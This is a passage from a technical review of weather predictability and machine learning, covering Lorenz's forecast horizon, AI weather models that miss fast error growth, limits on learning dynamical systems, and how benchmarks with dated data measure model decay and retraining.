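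This limit applies to the weather on a particular day. Forecasters can still make useful forecasts of the average over a longer period, because averaging removes much of the unpredictable detail and the slow parts of the climate system continue to influence the weather.

The turbulence simulations in *Statistical predictability in two-dimensional turbulence* show the error climbing in this way. Two flows that started almost alike first diverged at small scales, and a sharp front of error then moved up to larger ones. *Turbulence Physics Governs a Scaling Law for the Machine-Learning Predictability Ceiling* (2026) derives how fast the energy of the error grows. In the range of sizes where Lorenz's power law holds, the energy of all eddies below a given size is proportional to that size to the power 2/3, and so is the time the front takes to reach that size. The energy of the error therefore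 grows in proportion to time instead of doubling at regular intervals, which limits how far ahead machine-learning models can forecast the flow.

### The assumption about small eddies

The sum is finite only if the steps shrink fast enough, which depends on how much energy the small eddies have. The energy spectrum E(k) describes how the wind's energy is distributed across eddy sizes, where k, the wavenumber, is large for small eddies. Lorenz assumed that E(k) is proportional to k^(−5/3), so halving the eddy size cuts the energy density to about a third. If E(k) is instead proportional to k^(−3), the density falls to an eighth, and the small eddies are much slower.

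A short argument from units gives the step times. If a step time depends only on k and E(k), the only combination of the two that has the dimension of time is

1 / √(k³E(k))

For an energy spectrum with slope −p, the turnover time of eddies at wavenumber k is proportional to k^(−β), where β = (3 − p)/2. A slope of −5/3 gives β = 2/3, which is Lorenz's value. At a slope of −3, β is zero and errors take equally long to spread from each scale to the next larger one. The total time then has no limit, so better measurements of small eddies keep extending the forecast range.

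Lorenz only extrapolated to a slope of −3. Leung and colleagues ran his model with that slope and found a β of 0.05. They then simulated the full two-dimensional flow in five pairs of runs, where the two runs in each pair differed only by a small initial error, and found a β of 0.24. The table shows the worked sum with these values, again using 4 days for the last step.

| Slope of the energy spectrum | β | Each step down multiplies the time by | Horizon | Gain from perfecting everything below the fifth step |
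|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5/3 | 2/3 | 0.63 | 10.8 days | 1.1 days |
| −7/3 | 1/3 | 0.79 | 19.4 days | 6.1 days |
| −3, simulated flow | 0.24 | 0.85 | 26 days | 11 days |
| −3, Lorenz's model run again | 0.05 | 0.97 | 117 days | 99 days |
| −3, as Lorenz expected | 0 | 1 | No limit | No limit |

The real atmosphere has a slope near −3 at the scale of large weather systems and near −5/3 at smaller scales. Leung and colleagues argue that the smaller scales determine whether a finite limit exists, because they make up the long tail of the sum. Until recently, global weather models were too coarse to include the −5/3 range.

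### Disputes over the horizon

The best-known objection to Lorenz's model is that he emphasised results for a −5/3 spectrum but used equations for two-dimensional flow, which produce a slope of −3 when driven at large scales. Rotunno and Snyder (2008) examined this mismatch in *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*. According to Leung and colleagues, they concluded that predictability depends much more on the slope than on which equations produce it. The objection therefore doesn't undermine Lorenz's conclusion, provided that he had the slope right.

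A more serious objection seems to come from a theorem that, in two-dimensional fluids with viscosity (internal friction), the error at any later time is at most the initial error multiplied by some finite number L. A small enough initial error therefore allows a forecast of any length, whatever the slope. Leung and colleagues reconciled the two results by examining L, which grows exponentially with a quantity that adds up how sharply the wind varies from place to place, over all scales. With a slope shallower than −3, this quantity keeps rising as a model includes smaller eddies, until the model reaches the tiny scale at which viscosity smooths the flow. Weather models would have to become at least seven or eight orders of magnitude finer to reach that scale, so the theorem, though true, doesn't help weather forecasters.

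For three-dimensional fluids, mathematicians don't know whether the equations have a strict barrier of the kind Lorenz described. Palmer, Döring and Seregin, in *The real butterfly effect* (2014), judged that it exists at least for practical purposes, for errors small compared with weather systems but still far above the scale of viscosity. They also found that the barrier is intermittent. Small errors spread rapidly to larger scales on some days but not on others, and a set of forecasts from slightly different starting points can show in advance which kind of day to expect.

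The name "butterfly effect" comes from the image of a butterfly in Brazil that sets off a tornado in Texas. Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, used it for the fixed forecast horizon that remains however small the initial uncertainty is. In reply, a letter in Physics Today headed *Butterfly effects* argued that a butterfly can't cause a tornado, because friction between molecules damps such tiny motions before they can spread. That may well be right about butterflies, but forecasters start with errors in eddies many kilometres across, which molecular friction doesn't remove.

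Durran and Gingrich (2014) raise a more practical objection. In forecasts of two winter storms, they found that the initial errors were greatest at the longest wavelengths. An error already present in the largest eddies doesn't have to spread up from smaller ones, so such forecasts can fail well before Lorenz's horizon, and better measurement of the large scales would improve them. Even if the horizon is real, a forecast that fails on day six may have missed predictable structure.

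### Lorenz 96, the standard test bed

Researchers can't rerun the real atmosphere with a slightly different start, so they often use a small artificial system that Lorenz proposed in 1996. The two-scale version of Lorenz 96 has a ring of slow variables X, which stand for large-scale weather, and attaches a group of fast variables Y to each, which stand for small-scale processes such as clouds. In a common setting there are 8 slow variables with 32 fast ones each, or 264 in all, and they change according to

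dXᵢ/dt = Xᵢ₋₁(Xᵢ₊₁ − Xᵢ₋₂) − Xᵢ + 20 − (sum of the 32 Y's attached to Xᵢ)

dYᵢ,ⱼ/dt = −100 Yᵢ,ⱼ₊₁(Yᵢ,ⱼ₊₂ − Yᵢ,ⱼ₋₁) − 10 Yᵢ,ⱼ + Xᵢ

The products make neighbours influence one another and produce chaos. The terms −X and −10Y act as friction, and the constant 20 keeps the system moving. Each slow variable drives its own fast variables, which affect it in turn through their sum, so an error in a single Y soon reaches the X's. One unit of time corresponds to about five days of weather.

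This is a clean experiment because the researcher knows the exact equations and can generate as much data as she likes. The system is also far simpler than the atmosphere, which has a continuous range of scales instead of two separate ones. Some researchers use more levels. *Logit–Koopman coordinates for scale-resolved forecast-error growth in a three-level Lorenz-96 system* (2026) tracks the energy of the error as it passes among three levels, and shows that when two levels exchange energy, one gains exactly what the other loses.

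### AI models that see only the large scales

AI weather models learn from a record of past weather that leaves out most small-scale motion. A typical model takes the state of the global atmosphere, predicts the state 6 to 24 hours later, and uses that prediction as input to forecast further ahead. Earlier tests showed that such models lack the butterfly effect. Two forecasts started from almost identical states drift apart steadily, whereas in physics-based models the difference between them grows rapidly at first.

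Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, traced this to the training data. They generated about 680 years of artificial weather with Lorenz 96 and trained twelve neural networks on it. Six learned to predict the next state and six the previous one. In each direction, three networks received only the slow variables and three received all 264 variables. Each group of three had one network for each time step, equivalent to about 36 minutes, 3 hours and 6 hours. All twelve had the same design and measure of error.

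The networks given the least information made the best forecasts. The network given all the variables at the shortest time step was about seven times worse at forecasting the slow variables than the one given only the slow variables every six hours. But it reproduced the rapid early growth of errors, whereas in the six-hour network small errors in the slow variables grew at about an eighth of the true rate.

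Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute this to the variables each network has to track. A network that follows the fast variables makes small errors in them at every step, which grow quickly and spread to the slow variables. A network trained without the fast variables can only learn their average effect on the slow ones, but that is most of what it needs to forecast them. Physics-based models usually gain from finer resolution because they then rely less on hand-written formulas for clouds and other small processes. The coarse network learns a substitute for these formulas from the data.

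The coarse network doesn't change how far ahead the system itself can be predicted. Errors in the fast variables still spread to the slow ones, whether or not the network represents the fast variables. The network only avoids adding fast-growing errors of its own, so its slow error growth isn't evidence that the real system stays predictable for longer.

The networks that ran backwards support the same explanation. Friction destroys information about the past, so the Lorenz 96 equations blow up almost at once when run in reverse. The network with complete data blew up too, but the coarse networks predicted the past quite well. On real weather, a model trained with 24-hour steps made skilful predictions up to 9.1 days into the future and 6.5 days into the past. It had learned a system that is smoother than the real one and easier to run in reverse.

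Next, the researchers tested Pangu-Weather, an AI weather model published in 2023 with four separate networks, which have time steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. They ran each network on its own from 24 starting dates in 2020 and 2021, with 16 slightly different initial states per date. They counted a forecast as skilful while the correlation between its predicted departures from normal and the actual ones stayed above 0.6. The 24-hour network was skilful for 9.3 days and the 1-hour network for only 2.0. But the 1-hour network's errors grew first at small scales and then at larger ones, more like those of a physics-based model.

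The evidence from Pangu-Weather is weaker than that from Lorenz 96. The 1-hour network takes 48 steps to reach day two, while the 24-hour network takes two, so small mistakes that build up as the network reuses its own output may explain part of the lost skill. The 1-hour network also becomes unstable near the poles, which Hassanzadeh and colleagues acknowledge causes some of its rapid error growth. Lorenz 96 provides a partial check on the effect of extra steps. Networks given only the slow variables mostly kept their slow error growth even at the shortest time step, so more steps alone don't produce a butterfly effect in that system.

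Computer hardware can also distort the results of such tests. Pangu-Weather's errors grew noticeably faster with less precise arithmetic, because rounding kept adding small random disturbances. The tests used higher precision throughout, and a check confirmed that identical starting conditions gave identical forecasts.

The result also bears on an old argument that weather could not be forecast from data alone, which holds for forecasting from analogues but not for learning from data in general. Lorenz had studied the analogue method, in which a forecaster looks for a past day almost identical to today and assumes that the weather will continue as it did then. A later estimate put the record needed for this at about 10^30 years, whereas AI weather models train on about forty. They need less data partly because they learn only large scales, where errors grow slowly. They also learn a smooth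 rule instead of searching for a match, and can apply what happened in one region to another.

### Skilful forecasts with the wrong flow of energy

A month later, in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, a second team (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) examined four AI models that produce ensembles, which are sets of forecasts whose spread should reflect the uncertainty. The team compared them with IFS-ENS, the physics-based ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Three of the models are GenCast from Google DeepMind, FourCastNet 3 from Nvidia and AIFS-ENS from ECMWF. The fourth, NeuralGCM-ENS, is a hybrid that solves physical equations for the large-scale flow and uses a neural network for smaller processes such as clouds. Each model produced 50 forecasts from 26 June 2021, a time of strong thunderstorms over North America, and the team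 followed the winds for five days at the height with about half of the atmosphere's mass below it.

At scales of 4,000 km and more, the spread of all four ensembles grew realistically. At about 400 km, the spread of the physics-based ensemble, GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and AIFS-ENS was already saturated at the start, so it had no room to grow. NeuralGCM-ENS started with less than a tenth of that spread. Its spread should then have risen quickly, but it fell during the first few hours and settled too low.

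Chen and colleagues conclude that the AI models struggle to reproduce the rapid early growth of small errors, but their results show this clearly only for NeuralGCM-ENS. GenCast also produces output only every 12 hours, which would hide much of what happens in the first hours. A fairer test of the other three models would start them with a much smaller spread.

In the atmosphere, small eddies on balance pass energy to larger ones. After 108 hours, the small scales in the physics-based ensemble had lost energy, as expected. In GenCast and AIFS-ENS they had gained it, and in FourCastNet 3 the change was close to zero, with an artificial peak near 400 km. NeuralGCM-ENS moved energy in the right direction but had too little of it at small scales. The three purely data-driven models had about the right amount of energy at each scale but the wrong flow between scales, so checking only the amounts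 would not have revealed the error.

The team suggests that the type of random noise matters. GenCast and AIFS-ENS create their different forecasts with noise that is independent from place to place, which may add energy at small scales. The other two use noise that varies smoothly over space. This is only a plausible guess, because the comparison covers one starting date and the four models differ in many other ways. The comparison is also imperfect because the AI models started from a historical reconstruction of the weather, while IFS-ENS started from its own set of slightly different initial states.

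Both studies use physics-based models as the reference for how errors should grow. Hassanzadeh and colleagues warn that these models have known shortcomings, and that an AI model isn't necessarily wrong when it disagrees with one, since it may be forecasting the weather in a different way. Only comparison with later observations can show which forecasts are better, and AI models do well on common measures of accuracy. Slow error growth inside the model may be harmless or even helpful to a user who wants to know where a storm will be in five days, but it is a concern if she relies on small changes to the starting state to judge how uncertain the forecast is. Hassanzadeh and colleagues also ask whether the missing physics explains why AI models struggle with unprecedented extremes, and whether it will distort long climate simulations.

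### Systems that no algorithm can learn

Lorenz's horizon limits even a forecaster who knows a system's laws exactly. Learning those laws from data has a separate limit. In *Adversarial dynamical systems characterize when data-driven learning succeeds or fails* (2026), Matthew Colbrook, Igor Mezić and Alexei Stepanenko, of the University of Cambridge and the University of California, Santa Barbara, proved that for some systems no algorithm can learn them reliably, even with infinite data.

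The Koopman operator turns complicated behaviour into a linear form. Take a system in which a number x becomes x² at every step. The rule isn't linear, but the logarithm of x doubles each time, which is a linear change. The Koopman operator extends this idea by tracking how every function of the state changes from one step to the next, and this change is always linear. For a simple system, the operator breaks the motion into separate modes, each with its own frequency. A chaotic system often has a continuous spread of frequencies instead, and then predictions can be accurate in the short term but unreliable in the long term.

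The three mathematicians found two main reasons why learning fails. An algorithm may be unable to tell when it has seen enough data, or the patterns may be hidden or too hard to tell apart. They classified problems by how many successive steps the learning requires. For example, an algorithm may have to gather ever more data at one level of detail before it can move to a finer one. Without the right steps in the right order, no algorithm can do better than 50/50.

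The team designed these systems to fool algorithms, much as ethical hackers design attacks on a network. Their existence rules out a method with a guarantee for every dynamical system. It doesn't show how often such systems occur in practice, or whether a particular hospital or grid operator is dealing with one. The University of Cambridge also suggests that the same instability may explain why chatbots drift into invented facts, but this is an analogy that a proof about dynamical systems doesn't establish.

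The same team built an algorithm with bounds on its error and tested it on more than 40 years of Arctic sea ice data. According to the university, the algorithm found hidden patterns in the ice's decline and outperformed leading AI models while running on an ordinary laptop. At least one real system with fast and slow change can apparently be learned well enough to be useful, though the algorithm's developers made the comparison themselves.

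Hazan and colleagues propose measuring how hard a system is to learn by counting the independent modes a predictor must track to keep its error below a chosen level. This number can be far smaller than the number of variables, especially in systems with friction, where the effects of the starting state soon fade. In chaotic systems it may be large or infinite. The group's positive results for nonlinear systems assume that nearby states never move further apart, which rules out chaos, so AI weather models succeed without any such guarantee.

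## How benchmarks differ from use, and tests on dated data

A developer can rarely tell from a proof whether her system works, so she usually relies on a benchmark. The typical benchmark differs from real use in seven ways, most of which make the score too high.

| In a typical benchmark | In use | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| A random choice of test examples | Every case comes after the training data | Too high if anything changes over time |
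| One snapshot | Years of operation | Too high or too low, depending on whether the period was a calm one |
| Labels that are available at once | Labels that arrive days or years later | Too high for any model that keeps updating |
| Predictions that change nothing | People who react to predictions | Wrong in either direction |
| One time scale, such as a month of hourly data | Daily, yearly and slower change together | Hides errors on scales that the test is too short or too coarse to cover |
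| Clean, selected inputs | Late, missing and faulty inputs, but often many more of them | Too high where live data are messy, too low where users know more |
| Inputs that contain information from the future | No such information | Too high, sometimes by a lot |

Random splits inflate test scores most when neighbouring examples are alike. Suppose a developer has a year of hourly electricity demand and sets aside a random fifth of the hours for testing. For 96% of the test hours (1 − 0.2²), at least one of the two neighbouring hours is then in the training set. A model given the date and hour can score well by interpolating between known readings, which it can't do when predicting tomorrow's demand.

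*TabReD* (Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues, 2024) examines 100 datasets used to compare models on tables of data. Among those without faults, 53 contained data that was collected over time and may drift, but only 15 of those 53 had the dates needed for a chronological test. Researchers had used random splits even for electricity prices, flight delays and bike rentals. The inputs were also poorer than in industry. For example, one flight-delay dataset gives little more than the airline and the two airports.

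### How the future leaks into a backtest

Leakage means a model has information during a test that it wouldn't have in use. Rubachev and colleagues found it in 11 of the 100 datasets, including popular ones on electricity and bike rentals. The causes were mistakes in preparing the data, near-duplicate examples and unsuitable splits.

Splitting by date removes some leaks but not all. A backtest, in which a model forecasts past events as if they were still to come, can leak in at least four other ways:

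- Agencies revise their figures. If a test of epidemic forecasts uses case counts that a health agency corrected weeks later, the model gets numbers that nobody had on the day.
- Developers often rescale inputs by their average over the whole record, which includes the test years.
- A developer may try fifty versions of a model on the test years and report the best one.
- Many models build on a larger model that somebody else trained on recent text or images. A language model that "forecasts" an election of 2024 may have read the result.

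The last kind is the hardest to rule out, because it depends on knowing everything the larger model was trained on.

### An early collection of dated tests

In *Wild-Time*, Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022) assembled five collections of data labeled by date: portraits from American school yearbooks, satellite images, hospital records, news headlines, and titles of papers on arXiv, the online research archive. They trained models on the years up to a cutoff and tested them on later years. With ordinary training, accuracy fell from 98.0% to 79.5% in telling male from female portraits, from 79.4% to 70.4% in sorting headlines, and from 53.8% to 45.9% in sorting paper titles. On satellite images, it fell by only four percentage points.

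The paper's summary gives an average drop of 20%. In its main table, models trained in the ordinary way lose an average of 11.5 points across six tasks, or about 15% of the starting score. Neither figure shows how common such losses are, because Yao and colleagues accepted only datasets on which scores dropped substantially. They also wanted gradual change, so they left out a drug-binding dataset on which scores collapsed suddenly.

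The benchmark compared 13 training methods, several of them designed for changing data, and none was consistently better than ordinary training. Some methods used dates to group the examples into periods, but none gave the model the date as an input, so the benchmark didn't test the remedy that De Silva and colleagues later proposed.

### Portraits, reviews and abstracts

In July 2026, Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, published a more detailed comparison, which asked whether some kinds of model age better than others. They used three collections:

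- 37,921 yearbook portraits from 1905 to 2013, in which the model had to identify the pupil's sex
- 300,000 Amazon reviews from 2014 to 2023, in which it had to predict the number of stars from the text
- titles and abstracts of arXiv papers from 2000 to 2025, which it had to sort into seven subjects

They divided the reviews into half-years and the other collections into years. For each period, they trained a model on all the data through that period and tested it on every period. The results form a matrix with one row per training cutoff and one column per test period. Cells on the diagonal show a model's score on the last period it was trained on, using examples held back from training. Cells to the right of the diagonal show its scores on later periods. "Decay" is the average of the diagonal minus the average of all the cells to its right, or the reverse when the score measures error.

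The researchers trained some models on the collection alone. Others used a pretrained encoder, a network already trained on a large general collection to turn images or text into lists of numbers. The researchers kept this encoder frozen, meaning unchanged, and trained only a small classifier on those numbers.

On the portraits, convolutional networks, which detect small local patterns anywhere in an image, had the highest accuracy within the training period and lost the most accuracy after it. The two larger ones lost 13.7 and 13.9 points, while the frozen encoders lost 7.9 to 10.4. The smallest plain network, which has no built-in assumptions about how images are laid out, lost 7.1.

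Holzinger and Colletti explain this by the features each model uses. The sharpest differences between male and female portraits in a given period come from details such as hairstyle, and fashion changes those details first. They also mapped which pixels most affected the answer. As the training data grew to include the years from 1950 to 1970, the most influential pixels for a convolutional network narrowed from the cheeks and mouth to two spots at the eyes. For the plain network, the influential pixels stayed spread over the whole picture, including the background.

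The figures support this plausible explanation less well than they seem to. Guessing gets about 50% of the portraits right, so an accurate model's score can fall further than a poor model's before reaching that level. The table gives the same losses as a share of each model's lead over guessing.

| Model | Latest training year | Later years | Points lost | Share of its lead over guessing lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
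| Large convolutional network | 92.7% | 79.0% | 13.7 | 32% |
| Smallest plain network | 69.4% | 62.3% | 7.1 | 37% |
| ConvNeXt-S, frozen | 79.8% | 70.6% | 9.2 | 31% |
| ViT-S16, frozen | 72.2% | 61.8% | 10.4 | 47% |
| DINOv3-S, frozen | 65.8% | 57.9% | 7.9 | 50% |

By this measure, most of the frozen encoders aged faster than the convolutional networks. The convolutional networks also remained the most accurate on future years. Holzinger and Colletti advise developers to consider how long a model must last between updates as well as its initial accuracy. On average, though, the model that was most accurate at the start was still the best choice for future portraits. The models' curves crossed only at very long gaps, when all of them were close to guessing.

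The averages also weight the training cutoffs unevenly, whereas the diagonal counts each cutoff once. A model trained up to 1905 has 103 later years to test on, while one trained up to 2012 has only one. About three quarters of the future cells therefore come from models with cutoffs in the earlier half of the years. These models had the fewest portraits to learn from, so some of the measured decay must come from small training sets.

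The pattern is less regular at individual cutoffs. Among models trained up to 1944, the frozen encoders lost 21.4 points and the convolutional networks lost 16.7. Models trained up to 1978 or 2012 mostly did better on later years than on the last year of their training period.

The reviews support the explanation better. Error here is the squared difference between predicted and actual stars, averaged so that each star rating counts equally. Recurrent networks, which read a review word by word, and Transformers, which relate all its words to one another, had the lowest errors in the training period. The best recurrent network had an error of 0.680. On future reviews, the recurrent networks' errors grew by 0.106 to 0.128, compared with 0.075 to 0.089 for simple networks that ignore word order. The frozen encoders' errors grew by 0.043 to 0.099, but were higher in the training period.

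When the training data ended in mid-2014, the recurrent networks did worse on future reviews than the networks that ignore word order, with an average error of 1.10 against 0.99. But averaged over all cutoffs, the recurrent networks did slightly better.

On the paper abstracts, models were scored on the chance that they rank a random paper on a subject above a random paper on something else. The models trained on the collection scored between about 97% and 98% in the training period and lost 2.7 to 3.4 points afterwards, and most frozen encoders lost about as much. DeBERTa-v3, the frozen encoder that aged best on the reviews, had the second-largest loss here, at 6.5 points, so how well a model ages depends on the task as well as the encoder.

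The text experiments also leaked later data into the models. Every trained text model started from the output of RoBERTa, an encoder from 2019, so a classifier "trained up to 2000" relied on an encoder that had learned from much later text. Holzinger and Colletti give this as a reason for the small losses on abstracts, since RoBERTa had already learned the new vocabulary. The frozen image encoders had the same advantage on the portraits but still did worse than the convolutional networks.

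### How rankings change on industrial data

Rubachev and colleagues at HSE University and the technology company Yandex built a benchmark to test models on data more typical of business than portraits and abstracts. It consists of eight industrial datasets, all split by date. The tasks include predicting house prices, loan defaults, restaurant cooking times, delivery times and travel times in a navigation app.

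One study tested four kinds of model on time splits, where the test data come from later dates than the training data, and on random splits of the same size. One was XGBoost, a widely used program that builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Another, TabR, looks up similar cases in its training data and bases its answer partly on them. The ranking of the models depended on the split. XGBoost's lead over the neural networks was smaller under time splits on most of the datasets. TabR did well under random splits, beating a plain neural network on two datasets and XGBoost on the weather data.

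Random splits favour models that look up similar cases, because the training set contains cases from the same days as the test set. In the full comparison on time-split data, TabR, a model of this kind, had an average rank of 6.0 and a plain neural network 5.0, where lower is better. XGBoost, a well-established method, stayed near the top with 2.9, behind only the averaged predictions of several neural networks, with 2.4. Models that looked best on the older benchmarks could therefore be poor choices for these companies.

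Developers normally hold back some of the data before the cutoff as a validation set, which they use to choose a model's settings and decide when to stop training. Rubachev and colleagues had used the most recent data for this, so their models never learned from the weeks just before the test. In a follow-up, *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, Cai and Ye (2025) kept the later test period but picked the validation examples at random from all the data before the cutoff. Most models improved. Those that look up similar cases improved the most, and the ranking moved back towards the one known from random splits.

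The gains from the random split were real, because no information from the test period leaked in. The lookup models had seemed weak partly because the newest examples were withheld. Cai and Ye traced the problem to the gap between training and test data and to a validation set that represented the test period badly. They then designed a split by date that did about as well as the random split and gave steadier results.

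They also found that trends and cycles visible in the raw data faded in the later layers of the neural networks. When they gave the networks the time as a set of adjustable waves plus a trend, the networks improved further. De Silva and colleagues did something similar with image tasks on an artificial timetable, but these data came from industry, and no researcher had designed the changes in them.

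### When a falling score means harder data

A model may score lower on later data because the later cases are harder, not because the model is out of date. *Tracking Adaptation Time* (Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, 2026) makes this objection to *Wild-Time* and similar benchmarks. In a plot of the yearbook portraits by decade, male and female pupils form separate clusters from 1955 to 1964 and overlap more and more afterwards. The later portraits would be harder to classify by sex even for a model trained on them.

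Their remedy is to compare an old model with a new one on the same data. Let A(t, τ) be the accuracy on period τ of a model trained on period t. The ratio

g(t, τ) = A(t, τ) / A(τ, τ)

is the share of the achievable accuracy that the old model still reaches. (They cap it at 1.) Their Temporal Adaptation Score does the same for several future periods at once, dividing the old model's average accuracy by the average accuracy of models trained on each of those periods.

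For one method on the portraits, accuracy around 1970 was 99% within the training period and 77% on later years, with an adaptation score of about 90%. An up-to-date model would therefore have reached roughly 86% on the later years (77/0.90). Of the 22 points lost, about 13 came from harder portraits and about 9 from the model's age. The diagonal of Holzinger and Colletti's matrix is also consistent with later portraits being harder. Their large convolutional network scored 97.1% on portraits from 1944 when trained up to that year, but 85.9% on those from 1978 when trained up to 1978.

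Yao and colleagues anticipated the objection in an appendix. They mixed data from all years into the training set and tested on the same later years. Accuracy on the later portraits rose to 94.6%, and scores rose on four of the other five tasks but fell on hospital readmission. The gains suggest that the later examples in those five tasks weren't too hard to learn. But they don't say whether they kept the test examples out of the mixed training set. If some test examples were included, the models may have memorized their answers.

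The adaptation score also has weaknesses, and it can be higher for a method that learns less from new data. A coin toss is right half the time in every period, so it gets a perfect score of 100%. In the tests on satellite images, simply continuing to train on new data gave 27.1% accuracy on future years and an adaptation score of 75.9%. A method that limits how far the model may change was slightly less accurate, at 26.8%, but had a higher adaptation score of 80.1%.

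Iovine and colleagues propose two further measures. The Stability Horizon is the longest time after training at which the ratio g is still above a chosen level. They set this level at 0.6 for the satellite images, so a model could lose over a third of the achievable accuracy and still count as stable. The Drift Horizon is the time until accumulated changes in accuracy pass a threshold. It uses plain accuracy, with no comparison to an up-to-date model, so the original objection applies to it too.

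Calculating the ratio requires labels from the later period, so an operator can only do it in hindsight. The up-to-date model also uses information that wasn't available when the old model made its predictions. A low ratio shows that retraining would have helped, but not that anyone could have foreseen the change.

### Whether regular retraining is enough

Retraining a model every week, as many engineers would suggest, keeps it from getting far out of date when the world changes slowly, but can fail badly when the world changes quickly and labels arrive late.

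Suppose the correct answer alternates between "yes" for 10 days and "no" for 10 days. Labels arrive three days late. Every day, a model retrains to give the majority answer from the last 10 labeled days.

| Day of the phase | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, out of 10, that match today's answer | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
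| Majority of the last 10 labels | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | tied | right | right |
| Latest label only | wrong | wrong | wrong | right | right | right | right | right | right | right |
| Calendar | right | right | right | right | right | right | right | right | right | right |

The retrained model is wrong on seven days out of ten, tied on one and right on two. The two matching labels on day 1 come from the phase before last, when the answer was the same. A coin toss would do better, even though the model retrains daily. A model given the calendar is right on all ten days, while a model that uses only the latest label is wrong on three, because each switch shows up in its labels three days late.

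Retraining even more often wouldn't help, since the delay and the 10-day window cause the errors. With a shorter window, the model would react faster, but a single wrong label would affect it more. If the answer switched every 100 days, the same model would be wrong on only seven days in every 100 and tied on one. Retraining works well when the time between changes is much longer than the time it takes to notice them.

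When changes follow a schedule, a model that gets the date as an input can learn the schedule by retraining on several past cycles, so retraining and anticipating changes are compatible. The date doesn't help predict random switches.

Measured results also depend on the speed of change. In Holzinger and Colletti's tests, models trained on abstracts up to 2016 lost an average of 2.2 to 2.8 points over the following years, depending on the kind of model. Models trained up to 2024 lost only 0.2 to 0.5 points on abstracts from 2025. Yearly retraining would apparently remove nearly all of the loss on abstracts but not on reviews, where recurrent networks trained up to mid-2023 had an average error of about 0.65 on the last half-year of the training period and 0.71 on the next half-year.

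Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, measured the effect of retraining more directly, on 1.35 million loans. They trained XGBoost on loans issued before 2010 and used it to predict defaults among the loans of each year from 2010 to 2018. The score is the chance that the model rates a loan that defaulted as riskier than one that didn't, so random guessing scores 0.5.

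| Policy | Average score | Times retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.608 | 0 |
| Adjust the stated probabilities every year | 0.608 | 0 |
| Retrain when the data have changed enough | 0.641 | 1 |
| Retrain every year on the previous three years | 0.661 | 9 |

Yearly retraining increased the model's lead over guessing by about half, from 0.108 to 0.161. Retraining once and adjusting the probabilities twice achieved about 60% of that gain. Adjusting the probabilities every year left the ranking of borrowers almost unchanged, as expected, but reduced the average gap between predicted and actual default rates from 0.035 to 0.026.

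These results come from one preprint on one dataset, and the experiment was easier than real lending because it treated the outcome of every loan as known by the following year. Borrowers may default years after taking out a loan, so a real lender would have to retrain on older loans or incomplete outcomes, and would probably gain less from yearly retraining. The starting model had also seen only about two and a half years of loans, some of them from the financial crisis, so retraining may have helped by adding more data as well as newer data.

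Rahman and Tabassum tested a policy of retraining only when needed. They chose the amount of change that triggers an update by trying 69 settings on the same nine years that they used for the test. A lender in 2010 couldn't have done that, because the data from later years didn't exist yet. The result for yearly retraining doesn't have this problem, because its schedule was fixed from the start.

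### What dated data cannot show

Historical data contain only what happened under the decisions people made at the time. The loan dataset covers only loans that the lender granted. A new model would reject some of those borrowers and accept some applicants the lender turned down, whose outcomes nobody recorded. Similarly, if a new model sent drivers in TabReD's navigation data down a different road, the added traffic would slow that road, but the recorded travel times wouldn't change. A test on such data can measure how well a model would have predicted past outcomes, but not how its predictions would have changed them.

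The time scales in a dataset also limit what a test can show. The portraits are grouped by year, so tests on them can't show whether a model handles a weekly or seasonal cycle. Tests on the portraits and abstracts therefore provide little evidence about the 2022 claim, which concerns a mixture of fast and slow change.

The datasets do not yet cover the newest changes. The loans end in 2018, the reviews in 2023 and the abstracts in 2025. A developer who wants to know how a model will handle a change that began this summer has to wait for the labels. For large language models the wait is unavoidable, because their training text may cover most of any older dataset. Only questions about future events rule out this overlap.

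## Weather forecasts checked against what happened

Weather is the best-documented test of AI in an environment that changes on several scales. Gusts last seconds and seasons last months, and errors in the small motions spread to the large ones. Forecasting centres issue global forecasts at least twice a day, so a single year gives hundreds of forecasts for every place on Earth. The predicted weather can be checked within days, and the forecast doesn't affect it. AI models can also be compared with strong physics-based models, which solve the equations of moving air. Public archives such as WeatherBench 2 hold past forecasts from both kinds of model and records of the weather that followed, so other researchers can recheck a published comparison. Several groups did so in 2026 and disagreed about forecasts of record-breaking weather.

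### How AI weather models learn and who uses them

Most AI weather models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that ECMWF makes by combining old observations with a physical model. Training usually adjusts the network to reduce the squared error of its forecast for the next time step. This is close to the i.i.d. approach, with pairs of successive states as the examples. It can work because the physical laws that govern how weather changes stay the same.

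A model trained on squared error learns to forecast the average of the possible futures. If a storm is equally likely to pass north or south of a city, that average is a weak storm smeared over both paths. Such models are deterministic, meaning they give one value for each place and time. Newer probabilistic models, such as Google DeepMind's GenCast and WeatherNext 2 (also called FGN), produce ensembles of forecasts instead.

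Some major forecasting centres already run AI models beside their physics-based ones, Leonardo Olivetti of Uppsala University said in an interview for *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* (Tandon, 2026). An AI forecast takes minutes on a single graphics processor. But most AI models still take their starting state from a physics-based system, according to *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026). A centre that switched off its physics-based system would therefore lose the starting state for most AI models.

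### The case against AI on records

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, April 2026) compared three deterministic AI models with HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution forecast from its physics-based model. The AI models were GraphCast from Google DeepMind, Pangu-Weather from Huawei, and FuXi from a team in Shanghai. A record was any temperature or wind speed beyond any value in ERA5 for the same grid cell and calendar month from 1979 to 2017.

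For 2020, they found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records over land. One heatwave counts many times because it breaks records in many grid cells and on several days.

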